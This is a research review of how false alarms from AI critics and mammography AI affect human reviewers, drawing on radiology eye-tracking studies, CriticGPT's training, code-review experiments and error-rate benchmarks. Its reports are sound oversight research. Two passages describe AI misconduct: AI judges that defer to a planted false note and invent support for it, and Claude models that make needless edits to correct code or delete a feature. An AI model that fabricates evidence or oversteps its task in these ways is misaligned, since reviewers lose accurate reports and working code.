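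The third and fourth experiments were harder because the mass could be one of four cancerous or four benign types. Volunteers reported whether the image contained a mass and, if so, which type. Cancers again appeared in 2% of the images, and benign masses in another 2%. The third experiment used no software, while the fourth used red boxes. The table gives the error rates at these low base rates.

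| What the software did | One known cancer: cancers missed | Eight possible masses: cancers missed | Eight possible masses: healthy images wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software in the experiment | 10.2% | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% | n/a |
| Box only in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% | 47.0% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% | 16.3% | 32.2% |

The two tasks produced opposite results for false marks. When volunteers were looking for one known cancer, a missing box did more harm than a box in the wrong place. They missed 25.8% of the unboxed cancers, significantly more than the 10.2% missed by the group without software. Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment with British readers had a similar pattern.

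A misplaced box may have helped because images with a box were more likely to contain a cancer. About 6% of them did, compared with 0.5% of those without, so even a misplaced box was a good reason to look harder. Volunteers did spend slightly longer on healthy images with a box (0.75 seconds, compared with 0.67). The benefit would be much smaller with conventional CAD, which also marks most healthy women's mammograms.

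In the harder task, volunteers missed 24.4% of cancers when the box was in the wrong place and 16.3% when there was no box. The difference was statistically significant when Kunar and colleagues pooled the results for cancers and benign masses and for low and high base rates. Boxes on healthy images also led to many more wrong reports. Calculated from the average rates in the table, d', a measure of sensitivity, is about 2.0 without software, 1.4 with software but no box on the image, and 0.8 with a misplaced box. False marks therefore made volunteers worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and did not just change their threshold for reporting a cancer.

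This is some of the most direct evidence that false marks can cause misses. The software failed to mark the cancer in both conditions, which differed in whether it had marked something else. The true effect may be larger than the measured one. Volunteers did not have to say where the mass was, so someone who overlooked a cancer but mistook the boxed area for a mass was credited with finding it. This could have happened often, since volunteers reported a mass on almost half of the healthy images that had a box.

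False marks also made volunteers worse at classifying the cancers they detected. In the fourth experiment, they correctly called 73.7% of these cancerous when there was no box and 60.1% when the box was in the wrong place. Kunar and colleagues suggested that volunteers might have assumed that anything outside the box was benign. That assumption should have made them better at identifying benign masses outside the box, but they became slightly worse. A simpler explanation is that some of them were classifying the healthy tissue inside the box.

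The size of the harm is much less certain. In the fifth experiment, 24 new volunteers did the harder task only at a base rate of 50%. They missed 17.7% of the cancers when the box was in the wrong place and 14.6% when there was no box, a much smaller gap. They reported a mass on 11% of the healthy images with a box, whereas the volunteers in the fourth experiment did so on 46% at the same base rate. The two groups may have differed, or seeing thousands of images, few of which had masses, may have changed how the earlier group responded.

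Kunar and colleagues thought that people might rely on the box more when they have to keep several possible targets in mind. If so, false marks could distract someone using an AI critic, who may be looking for many kinds of flaw, more than someone looking for a single known one. However, the volunteers were not radiologists, usually answered within about two seconds, and faced no consequences for mistakes. They also saw the box as soon as the image appeared, so they could not search unaided first.

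### Radiologists looked at less of the breast but performed better

Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists, who had 4 to 32 years of experience, as they read 150 screening examinations with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer. The AI gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rating an examination with cancer as more suspicious than one without | 93% | 97% |
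| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% (not significant) |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% (not significant) |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds (not significant) |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds (not significant) |

With AI, the radiologists looked at about 14% less of the breast and spent about 23% longer looking at the cancers. Their overall accuracy improved, so a narrower search is not harmful in itself. The AI was accurate enough on these cases that the areas it left unmarked seldom contained a cancer. Even without AI, the radiologists' fixations had covered only about a tenth of the breast, which suggests that radiologists also rely on peripheral vision.

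The order in which information appeared may have limited the harm. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that radiologists saw the AI's risk category for the examination first, and the marks only after clicking a button. Gommers and colleagues thought radiologists had followed their usual search until they clicked, and then looked mainly at the marked regions. This could also explain why the AI didn't help them look at the cancer any sooner. By contrast, AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that in a British study of virtual colonoscopy, CAD drew readers' attention to polyps more quickly but also made readings longer.

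The radiologists might have done even better by trusting the AI more. Jeremy Wolfe, who co-authored the 2012 letter-search experiment, wrote in an editorial that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists using it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes him as saying that they "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation." Their doubts could still be useful where the AI is less accurate.

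Wolfe also questioned how well the results would carry over to screening, where he put the base rate in North America at about 0.4%. Radiologists who are screening have less reason to keep searching after checking the marks, so they might cover even less of the breast. The study also provides little evidence about false marks, because its averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

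### When the AI was wrong

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose cases so that the AI would often be wrong. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI system. An eye tracker recorded their gaze both times. Lunit marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

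Forty of the women had cancer. The AI had correctly marked 26 of these cancers and missed 14. Among the 20 healthy women, it had raised false alarms on 14 and correctly cleared the other six.

| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 14 healthy women with false alarms | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |
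| 14 healthy women with false alarms | Length of each fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader caught 10 without AI but only five or six with it. On the false-alarm cases, where the AI marked healthy tissue, the typical reader correctly passed five or six of the 14 women with AI, up from three without it.

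This is the strongest recent evidence against the view that false alarms themselves cause the harm. The same readers used the same AI, and their performance suffered only where it had failed to mark a cancer. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who interpret the shorter fixations as a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. Experienced readers seem to have recognised many of these marks as wrong and moved on.

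However, the changes in gaze were small. Readers made about one fewer fixation on the missed cancers in a 30-second reading, which hardly explains why they lost almost half of the cancers they had caught before. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. An average over a whole examination cannot confirm this, because it doesn't show how long readers looked at the cancer itself.

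The visible scores may help explain why readers coped so well with false marks. Because the cut-off was 10 out of 100, many marks could have shown only a low level of suspicion. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly wanted to recall her without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores might have reassured readers, which would make these marks quite different from a CAD triangle or a critic's confident claim that a program contains a bug.

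The false marks could also do little additional harm, because readers had wanted to recall most of these 14 women even without AI. The median reader could have made at most three more wrong decisions. The AI had evidently marked tissue that people also find suspicious. A false mark on more ordinary healthy tissue, which readers would normally pass, might well have increased recalls, as false marks did in several earlier experiments.

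Every reader worked without AI first, so reading order could explain some of the results. In the second round, readers recalled fewer of both the women whose cancers the AI missed and the healthy women it falsely flagged. The same would happen if readers had raised their recall threshold for an unrelated reason, such as learning from the first round how hard the test was. However, their gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and practice should have affected the other cases too. Having half of the readers start with AI would have shown whether order mattered.

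The study was also small and used only one AI product, which the readers had little experience with. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in a clinic. Readers might have trusted it less if they had had time to learn about its errors, or more if they were used to seeing it perform well. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when its performance changes.

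Most importantly, the study did not test whether false marks cause missed cancers, because the 14 women with false alarms were healthy. Kunar and colleagues did test this and found that false marks increased misses in their harder task, but their volunteers had no medical experience.

False marks may still take up experienced readers' time, even if those readers can dismiss them. AuntMinnie reported that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. This count included correct marks, and cases with many marks may have been more complicated, so the marks may not explain all of the extra time.

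Taib and colleagues reasoned that readers may dismiss false marks, so they recommended that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers without increasing the number of marks. Changing the cut-off for marking a finding cannot reduce misses without adding marks, so manufacturers would need a more accurate system, or a way to show less suspicious findings without asking readers to check each one.

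## Experiments with people reviewing code and text with an AI critic

In several experiments, people reviewed work with an AI critic, but most of these experiments measured whether the critic helped overall, so they provide only indirect evidence about how its false alarms affect reviewers.

### The first test of AI critiques

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues asked labellers, people who write and judge training data for OpenAI, to list as many flaws as they could in short summaries. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was likely to be. The model had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, so some were bound to be wrong or trivial. Labellers could adopt a critique with one click, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted.

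Labellers might therefore have found more "flaws" only because they accepted false ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers also judged the critiques that labellers submitted, and accepted as valid 71% of those from labellers with AI help and 73% from labellers without it.

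Labellers with help were therefore about as accurate as those without it, but they wrote more critiques, including more invalid ones. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39, or about one extra invalid critique for every two extra valid ones.

Labellers showed no sign of being distracted by the model's critiques from flaws it had not mentioned, but the experiment was not a good test of this. Labellers with help reported slightly more critiques that were valid and raised something new (0.24 per summary, compared with 0.18 without help), though the difference could be due to chance. Some of the critiques reported with help presumably came from the model, so those labellers could have found fewer flaws by themselves and still reported more.

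### How OpenAI trained and scored CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code two years later, using a stronger model and reinforcement learning. Training a critic this way requires people who can tell a good critique from a bad one, which is hard if the critic makes an obscure claim or if nobody knows which bugs a program contains. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert bugs.

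A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug and described the bug as a code reviewer would. In one example, a function that should have returned several separate lists returned the same list several times, so changing one changed them all. The contractor then ran an existing critic on the program three times, and was supposed to try a harder bug if the critic found this one all three times. Finally, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings of the critiques. CriticGPT was then trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

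Contractors also gave each critique separate ratings from 1 to 7 for whether it caught the inserted bug, missed any clear and severe problems, contained at least one nitpick, and contained at least one "fake problem", meaning a bug that did not exist.

This was a coarse measure of false alarms, because a critique with five invented bugs could get the same rating as a critique with one. Contractors also agreed less about invented bugs than about whether a critique had caught the known bug. An invented bug that fooled the contractor would have counted as real and might have raised the critique's overall rating. Training could therefore have favoured false claims that were hard to refute, although McAleese and colleagues did not test for this.

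By the contractors' ratings, CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked much less often than ChatGPT did, but still much more often than people did.

### Choosing between thoroughness and false claims

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues developed a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search that lets developers choose the balance between catching bugs and avoiding false claims without retraining the critic.

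Each of CriticGPT's comments begins by quoting a passage of the program. The procedure forces the model to start a quotation, so that it has to pick something to comment on, and generates four versions of the critique. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each of them to quote a further passage, and continues in this way for four rounds. This produces 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure chooses the one with the highest value of:

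reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a score of 2.0, while another has five comments and a score of 1.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique ranks higher, at 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, at 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced between two and five comments on average, and used the setting with about four comments for most of their results.

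The reward model limits the damage from a high bonus because it would give a low score to a long critique full of obviously false claims. But it was trained on contractors' ratings, so it probably screens out only the kinds of false claims that contractors noticed.

Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims, but it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on bugs that raters had found in real answers.

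### People working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write critiques of buggy programs, either from scratch or starting from CriticGPT's comments. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Those who started from CriticGPT's comments often left a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often edited one or added their own.

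Contractors with the AI critic wrote more thorough critiques than contractors without it. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone, but more than people did alone. So they recognised some of the critic's false alarms and included others in their critiques.

The teams of contractor and critic were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. If contractors had kept every correct comment and searched the code as carefully as they would have without the critic, they should have found at least a few bugs that it had missed. They may have searched less or deleted some correct comments. False comments could have contributed to either problem, but no group of contractors received only the correct comments, so the experiment cannot show whether they did.

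In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Contractors did only slightly better with critiques of both solutions, and the difference was not significant. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic, an early version without the search procedure, could not find the bugs in these harder programs. If it objected to both solutions anyway, its comments would have done little to help contractors choose.

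McAleese and colleagues said they did not know which balance between thoroughness and false claims would help human raters most. Ideally, they would have collected human ratings at each setting and trained a separate model on each set, but this was too expensive. A cheaper test would be to give reviewers the same programs with different numbers of false comments and count the bugs they missed. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published such an experiment with an AI critic. Trębacz and colleagues still had to guess at the balance for OpenAI's later code reviewer.

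The nearest substitute is a translation study, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), in which 42 professionals corrected machine translations with likely errors highlighted. Some highlights came from people and others from automatic methods. Their source made only a modest difference, while their usefulness depended strongly on the subject matter, the language and the editor's speed. This is mildly reassuring if the human highlights contained fewer false marks. But the highlights probably also differed in which errors they missed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of false alarms.

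Reviewers may also face fewer false claims now than in 2024, since *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to clean copies of scientific papers were clearly false.

### Developers who started from ChatGPT's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI review changes what developers find. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. About 70% of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional bugs.

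Developers wrote 24 of the reviews without AI. For another 24, they started from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4). For the last 24, they started from a list of all the planted issues and nothing else. The researchers wrote this list and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers that it was generated automatically. The table gives averages per review, except that the share of planted issues found is a median.

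| Measure | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review that developers received | n/a | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues from that review that developers kept | n/a | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Total time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Developers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

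On average, developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's review. The averages in the table give a lower figure, about 81%, probably because developers rejected a larger share of the issues in longer reviews.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, but developers who started from them ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. If they had also found half of the issues ChatGPT missed, they would have reached about 71%. Assuming they kept all the planted issues ChatGPT had listed, they seem to have found only about one in seven of those it missed.

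This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median. It also overstates the shortfall if the issues ChatGPT missed were harder for people to find too. Even so, the shortfall suggests that developers searched less thoroughly once they had ChatGPT's review. The study was too small to measure the overall effect precisely. Its results are compatible with the review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue.

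The AI reviews did not save time either, and developers took longer with them on average, although the differences were not significant. Even when the list was complete and correct, developers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. With that list, they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote everything themselves.

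### Distraction and reliance in the ChatGPT experiment

Developers may have found so few of the issues that ChatGPT had missed because minor and false comments distracted them, or because they relied on an incomplete list. Testing the complete list did not separate these explanations, because that list had neither the unhelpful comments nor the gaps. Separating them would have required one group that received only ChatGPT's correct comments on planted issues and another that received the complete list with false comments added.

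The complete list, which was short and accurate, does not seem to have stopped developers from looking further. Developers who received it added an average of 5.6 issues themselves. Developers without AI reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted, so they found about as many others, between five and six.

With ChatGPT's review, developers added only 4.7 issues. The review may have distracted them, since dealing with nearly nine comments could leave less time or inclination to search. But ChatGPT's longer list would also have included some issues that developers would otherwise have found themselves, which could explain the lower number.

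Tufano and colleagues concluded that developers had focused on the places the AI named. Without AI, developers commented on 484 different lines across all their reviews, compared with 371 when they started from ChatGPT's review and 407 when they started from the complete list. Because the number also fell with the complete list, false or minor comments cannot be the only cause of the drop.

These counts are weaker evidence of a narrower search than they appear, because developers who keep the same supplied comments will comment on the same lines even if each of them reads all the code carefully. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions, and the researchers did not track what developers looked at. The loss of variety could still matter to a team, because reviewers who start from the same AI review may be less likely to catch each other's misses.

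It is also unclear how many of ChatGPT's comments were false alarms. Two outside developers rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3 but did not check whether they were real. Planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that developers found without AI averaged 1.8, and other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. ChatGPT therefore added mostly minor comments. Developers kept 89% of its issues, but this does not show that 89% were correct. Because of the risk of bias, Tufano and colleagues recommended that developers review the code themselves before seeing the AI's comments.

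### When the existing comment is correct

An earlier experiment gave less reason to worry that a comment draws attention away from other bugs. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two code changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment that seemed to come from an earlier human reviewer and correctly pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

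In the first change, the comment was about a crash that would occur if the program received an empty, or "null", value, which reviewers rarely check for. In the second, it was about a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for. The table shows how many developers found each of the other two bugs.

| Code change and bug | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
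| First change, second bug of the same type | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First change, bug of a different type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second change, second bug of the same type | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second change, bug of a different type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about null values made developers much more likely to find the second bug of that type. None of the other differences was significant. Spadini and colleagues concluded that existing comments are useful reminders and do not prevent reviewers from finding other kinds of bugs.

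The second half of that conclusion is less certain. Developers who saw a comment found the different bug somewhat less often in both changes. Overall, 27 of 43 (63%) found it with a comment and 30 of 42 (71%) without one. With so few developers, the true effect could be anything from a loss of nearly 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10. Spadini and colleagues argued that a larger study would probably find only a trivial effect, which seems too confident given the 16-point gap in the first change.

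The experiment also did not test false alarms, because the comment was true. A single accurate comment takes little time to check, whereas the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study received nearly nine comments from ChatGPT. People may also expect more of an automated review, since they could easily assume that an AI critic has checked all of the code, while a colleague who points out one bug may not have.

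### Whether experts recognise false criticism

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) gave experts deliberately false criticism of teaching videos rather than code. Its AI judge, also called EduPanel, scores videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons for each score. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

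The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. This produced 26 usable errors, nine too favourable to the video and 17 too harsh. The experts were told to verify the AI's output but did not know about the planted errors.

Dong and colleagues call excessive praise a false positive and excessive criticism a false negative. This reverses the usual terms for a critic, whose false positives are reports of flaws that do not exist. They counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts caught 51% of the planted errors with too much praise and 40% of those with too much criticism. They also gave similarly low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

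The experts failed to reject false criticism 60% of the time, but there were too few planted errors to be confident that false criticism is harder to catch than false praise. Experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

However, experts could fail to reject a false criticism without acting on it. An expert who rated their agreement at 3 also counted as having failed to catch the error. Experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Of the revisions made in response to planted errors, 17% moved towards the planted score. Scoring the videos first probably gave the experts some protection that someone who starts from a critic's comments would not have.

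The experts would also have lost something by ignoring the AI. In a video about cell division, it correctly pointed out that the narrator placed DNA replication at the wrong stage, which all 12 experts had missed. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. Part of this improvement could have come from practice, because no group scored the videos twice without AI. The person who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments. When the researchers used only the experts' original scores as the reference, the improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

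The study shows that even attentive experts let many false criticisms through. But it did not measure whether a false criticism of one aspect of a video, such as its pacing, made experts overlook a real problem in another.

### Confirmation bias when people check an AI's claims

Reviewers who check a false claim do not always discover that it is false. People tend to favour evidence that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A reviewer who reads that line 10 has a bug may look for signs that it does.

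*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people judging an AI's answers, a task related to judging a critic's objections. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made their own guess and then questioned GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. If they had always accepted the AI's initial answer, they would have been right 75% of the time.

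Half of the participants also read arguments from the AI for both possible answers before their conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others). But these participants moved less towards the AI's answer, and they were more accurate on questions where the AI was wrong. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. It suggests that a critic might mislead people less if it also gave the best case that the code was sound.

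In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn contradictory statements out of the AI or pieced together useful information from its replies. In another 20, the AI had supported the correct answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues pointed out that looking for contradictions would work less well with a model whose false claims are consistent. It would also work less well with a critic that defends an invented bug convincingly.

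The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and access to other sources. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and the answer was again right 75% of the time. Half also received the AI's suggestions about what to look up. For questions the AI got wrong, specialists had confirmed that at least one suggestion was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

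The suggestions did not help, as people who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias would explain this, but the questions were also hard for non-experts, who may have misunderstood what they found. Either way, checking a critic's false alarm could leave a reviewer more convinced of it. The risk is probably smaller if the reviewer can settle the matter by running the code.

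Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a single false claim more directly in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using AI models as the judges. The judges evaluated another AI's work and could use tools to check it. Before the evaluation, they received a false note that appeared to come from an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge would otherwise have got right, even though the judge went on to collect decisive evidence.

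Brown and colleagues found that some judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, some made up support for the note, and some stopped investigating at the first sign that seemed to confirm it. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it. No people took part in this experiment, so it cannot show how often a false alarm makes a human reviewer stop searching early.

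## AI reviewers in daily use: error rates and how people respond

The harm false alarms do at work depends partly on how often current critics raise them. To measure how often, researchers need either work they know to be sound or people to check each comment. Many tests use only code with a known bug and have nobody check the comments. If a critic comments on something else in that code, it may have raised a false alarm or found a flaw that nobody had noticed.

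### Error rates on code

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) checked an AI reviewer's comments by hand in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They collected human reviewers' comments on 240 changes to open-source projects, then had ChatGPT review the 179 changes for which people had suggested an improvement. ChatGPT made about 2.4 times as many suggestions as the people had, but repeated only 45 of their 447 (10%). The figure rises to 23% with cases where ChatGPT identified the same problem but was vaguer or proposed a different remedy. ChatGPT was given one file at a time, but giving it more of each change led to even fewer matches with the human suggestions.

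Crupi and colleagues then inspected 292 of ChatGPT's other comments and felt able to judge 269. They considered 115 (43%) meaningful and 68 (25%) not meaningful. The other 86 (32%) were generic, such as requests to double-check the change. If this sample is typical, each change received between six and seven extra comments, of which about three were useful and one or two were wrong or irrelevant. One useful comment pointed out a bug the human reviewers missed, in which the code shortened one list and then stored it under another list's name. In a false comment, ChatGPT called a line redundant, citing an annotation elsewhere in the code that did not exist.

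These figures are weak evidence about today's critics because they come from GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old. The study also included no sound code, since a person had asked for an improvement to every file. The researchers, who did not work on the projects, counted a comment as meaningful if developers ought to consider it, so a comment could count without being correct.

Newer models find far more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used 1,800 review tasks built around human-verified bugs. The best AI reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the change and 64.2% of those they found afterwards, counting only its top five comments. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), tools including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Neither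 result includes a false-alarm rate on sound code.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) also measures the share of comments that a developer could act on, but all 584 of its code changes contain a known defect. The earlier *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers built on two frontier models and found that those designed to catch every hidden issue could produce many spurious findings. McAleese and colleagues had found the same trade-off between thoroughness and false alarms in CriticGPT.

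Two studies that did include correct code had very different results. The six current models in Farrag's study rejected 5.9% of correct short programs. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three Claude models to review and fix five correct code changes, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64% of its runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 100%. Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 80% of its runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%.

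The wording of the task probably explains much of this gap. An instruction to fix something implies that something is wrong, whereas Farrag's models could accept a program as it was. Five changes are also too few to estimate a general error rate. When the Claude models were given feedback from an automatic checker, which found nothing to act on, they correctly left the code alone in all 75 runs.

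### Error rates on research

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* provides the most direct measurement of false alarms on scientific papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to clean copies were clearly false. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the correctness of AI and human reviews of machine-learning papers, after removing human comments that seemed mistaken. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.2 scored 3.91, Gemini 3 Pro 3.69 and human reviewers 3.55. Most of the open models scored below the humans.

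These scores measure agreement with human reviewers, so a model could lose points for a valid objection that no person had raised. The benchmark includes no papers known to be sound, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. It does provide a limited measure of invention, which is how often models commented on figures when given only a paper's text. Every model did so, but less than once per 20 papers.

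Human reviewers raise false alarms too. Deng and colleagues found at least one mistaken point in 37% of the human reviews. They looked at points that the paper's authors disputed, and used the meta-review (a summary that accompanies the final decision) to settle who was right. The 37% figure is rough, because people who checked a sample of these judgements agreed with only 67% of them.

Existing software is not much help in filtering out false claims. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in human-written reviews, and specialised fact-checking programs did little better than chance at picking out those reviews. Models trained on such reviews did much better.

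*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested whether frontier models could recognise planted flaws in research plans. It used 1,858 pairs, each made up of a plan based on a published experiment and a copy with one flaw added, which typically changed about 2% of the text. Models saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose the sounder plan both times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Models may be better at this than the score suggests, because the researchers had removed the easiest pairs and estimated that about 14% of the rest were not valid tests.

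Although every pair included a sound plan, the test provides no false-alarm rate because the models could not answer that a plan had no serious flaw. But their explanations are a reason for caution. In one example, a model called a plan's exclusion of failed cases a "red flag" when it saw the sound plan first, and praised the same exclusion when it saw the flawed plan first. A human reviewer who read only one of these explanations would have had little warning that the model could also argue the opposite.

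### The record of older code checkers

Companies dealt with false alarms about code long before they had language models. Static analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it, also post comments on proposed changes. Google's rule was to remove a check if developers too often found its comments unhelpful, even if they were technically correct.

Developers often decline correct advice. *Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews* (Cirisci, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Amazon, where an analyser recommended adding a time zone to a timestamp. The developers accepted that the advice was generally sound but left the code alone because the change would have made no difference to their system. A company that counted every dismissed comment as a false alarm would misclassify this one, though it might still want to stop making the recommendation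 to that team.

It is also hard to find out what developers think of analysers' comments. Cirisci and colleagues cite studies in which developers rated fewer than 5% of them. At Amazon, developers replied to more than 15%, so the researchers tried using a language model to interpret the replies. Human experts who read the same conversations often disagreed about what the developers had meant, and frequently changed their minds after seeing the model's reasoning. A company that uses such feedback to decide which checks to remove is therefore relying on uncertain interpretations of replies to a minority of comments.

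### How often developers act on AI comments

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects. A language model classified most of the 31,073 replies, after the researchers checked on a sample that its classifications largely matched people's. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest.

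According to the developers, about 24% of the comments were false alarms. In one, CodeRabbit warned of a critical bug that would make a program load new pages forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would end. Another 24% were valid suggestions that developers rejected because they had deliberately chosen a simpler solution or preferred their own style. Most of the remaining rejections were for suggestions outside the purpose of the change. The rejection rate is therefore more than twice the rate of reported false alarms. Some of the reported false alarms could also be true warnings that developers wrongly dismissed.

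The figures also cover only comments that received a reply, about 9% of the CodeRabbit comments in these projects. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, and to fix the code without replying when they agree. Other studies count a comment as a success if somebody marks the discussion as resolved, and most report higher rates. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, used this measure for 54,713 comments on open-source Python projects. For companies, Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, cites a figure from the appliance maker Beko, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites one for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written best practices.

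| AI reviewer | What researchers counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit, open-source projects | Replies that accepted the comment | 36.4% of comments with replies |
| Copilot, open-source projects | Resolved discussions | 72.9% |
| Cursor, open-source projects | Resolved discussions | 67.2% |
| Codex, open-source projects | Resolved discussions | 54.8% |
| Assistant at Beko | Resolved comments | 73.8% |
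| AutoCommenter at Google | Resolved comments (an estimate) | About 40% |

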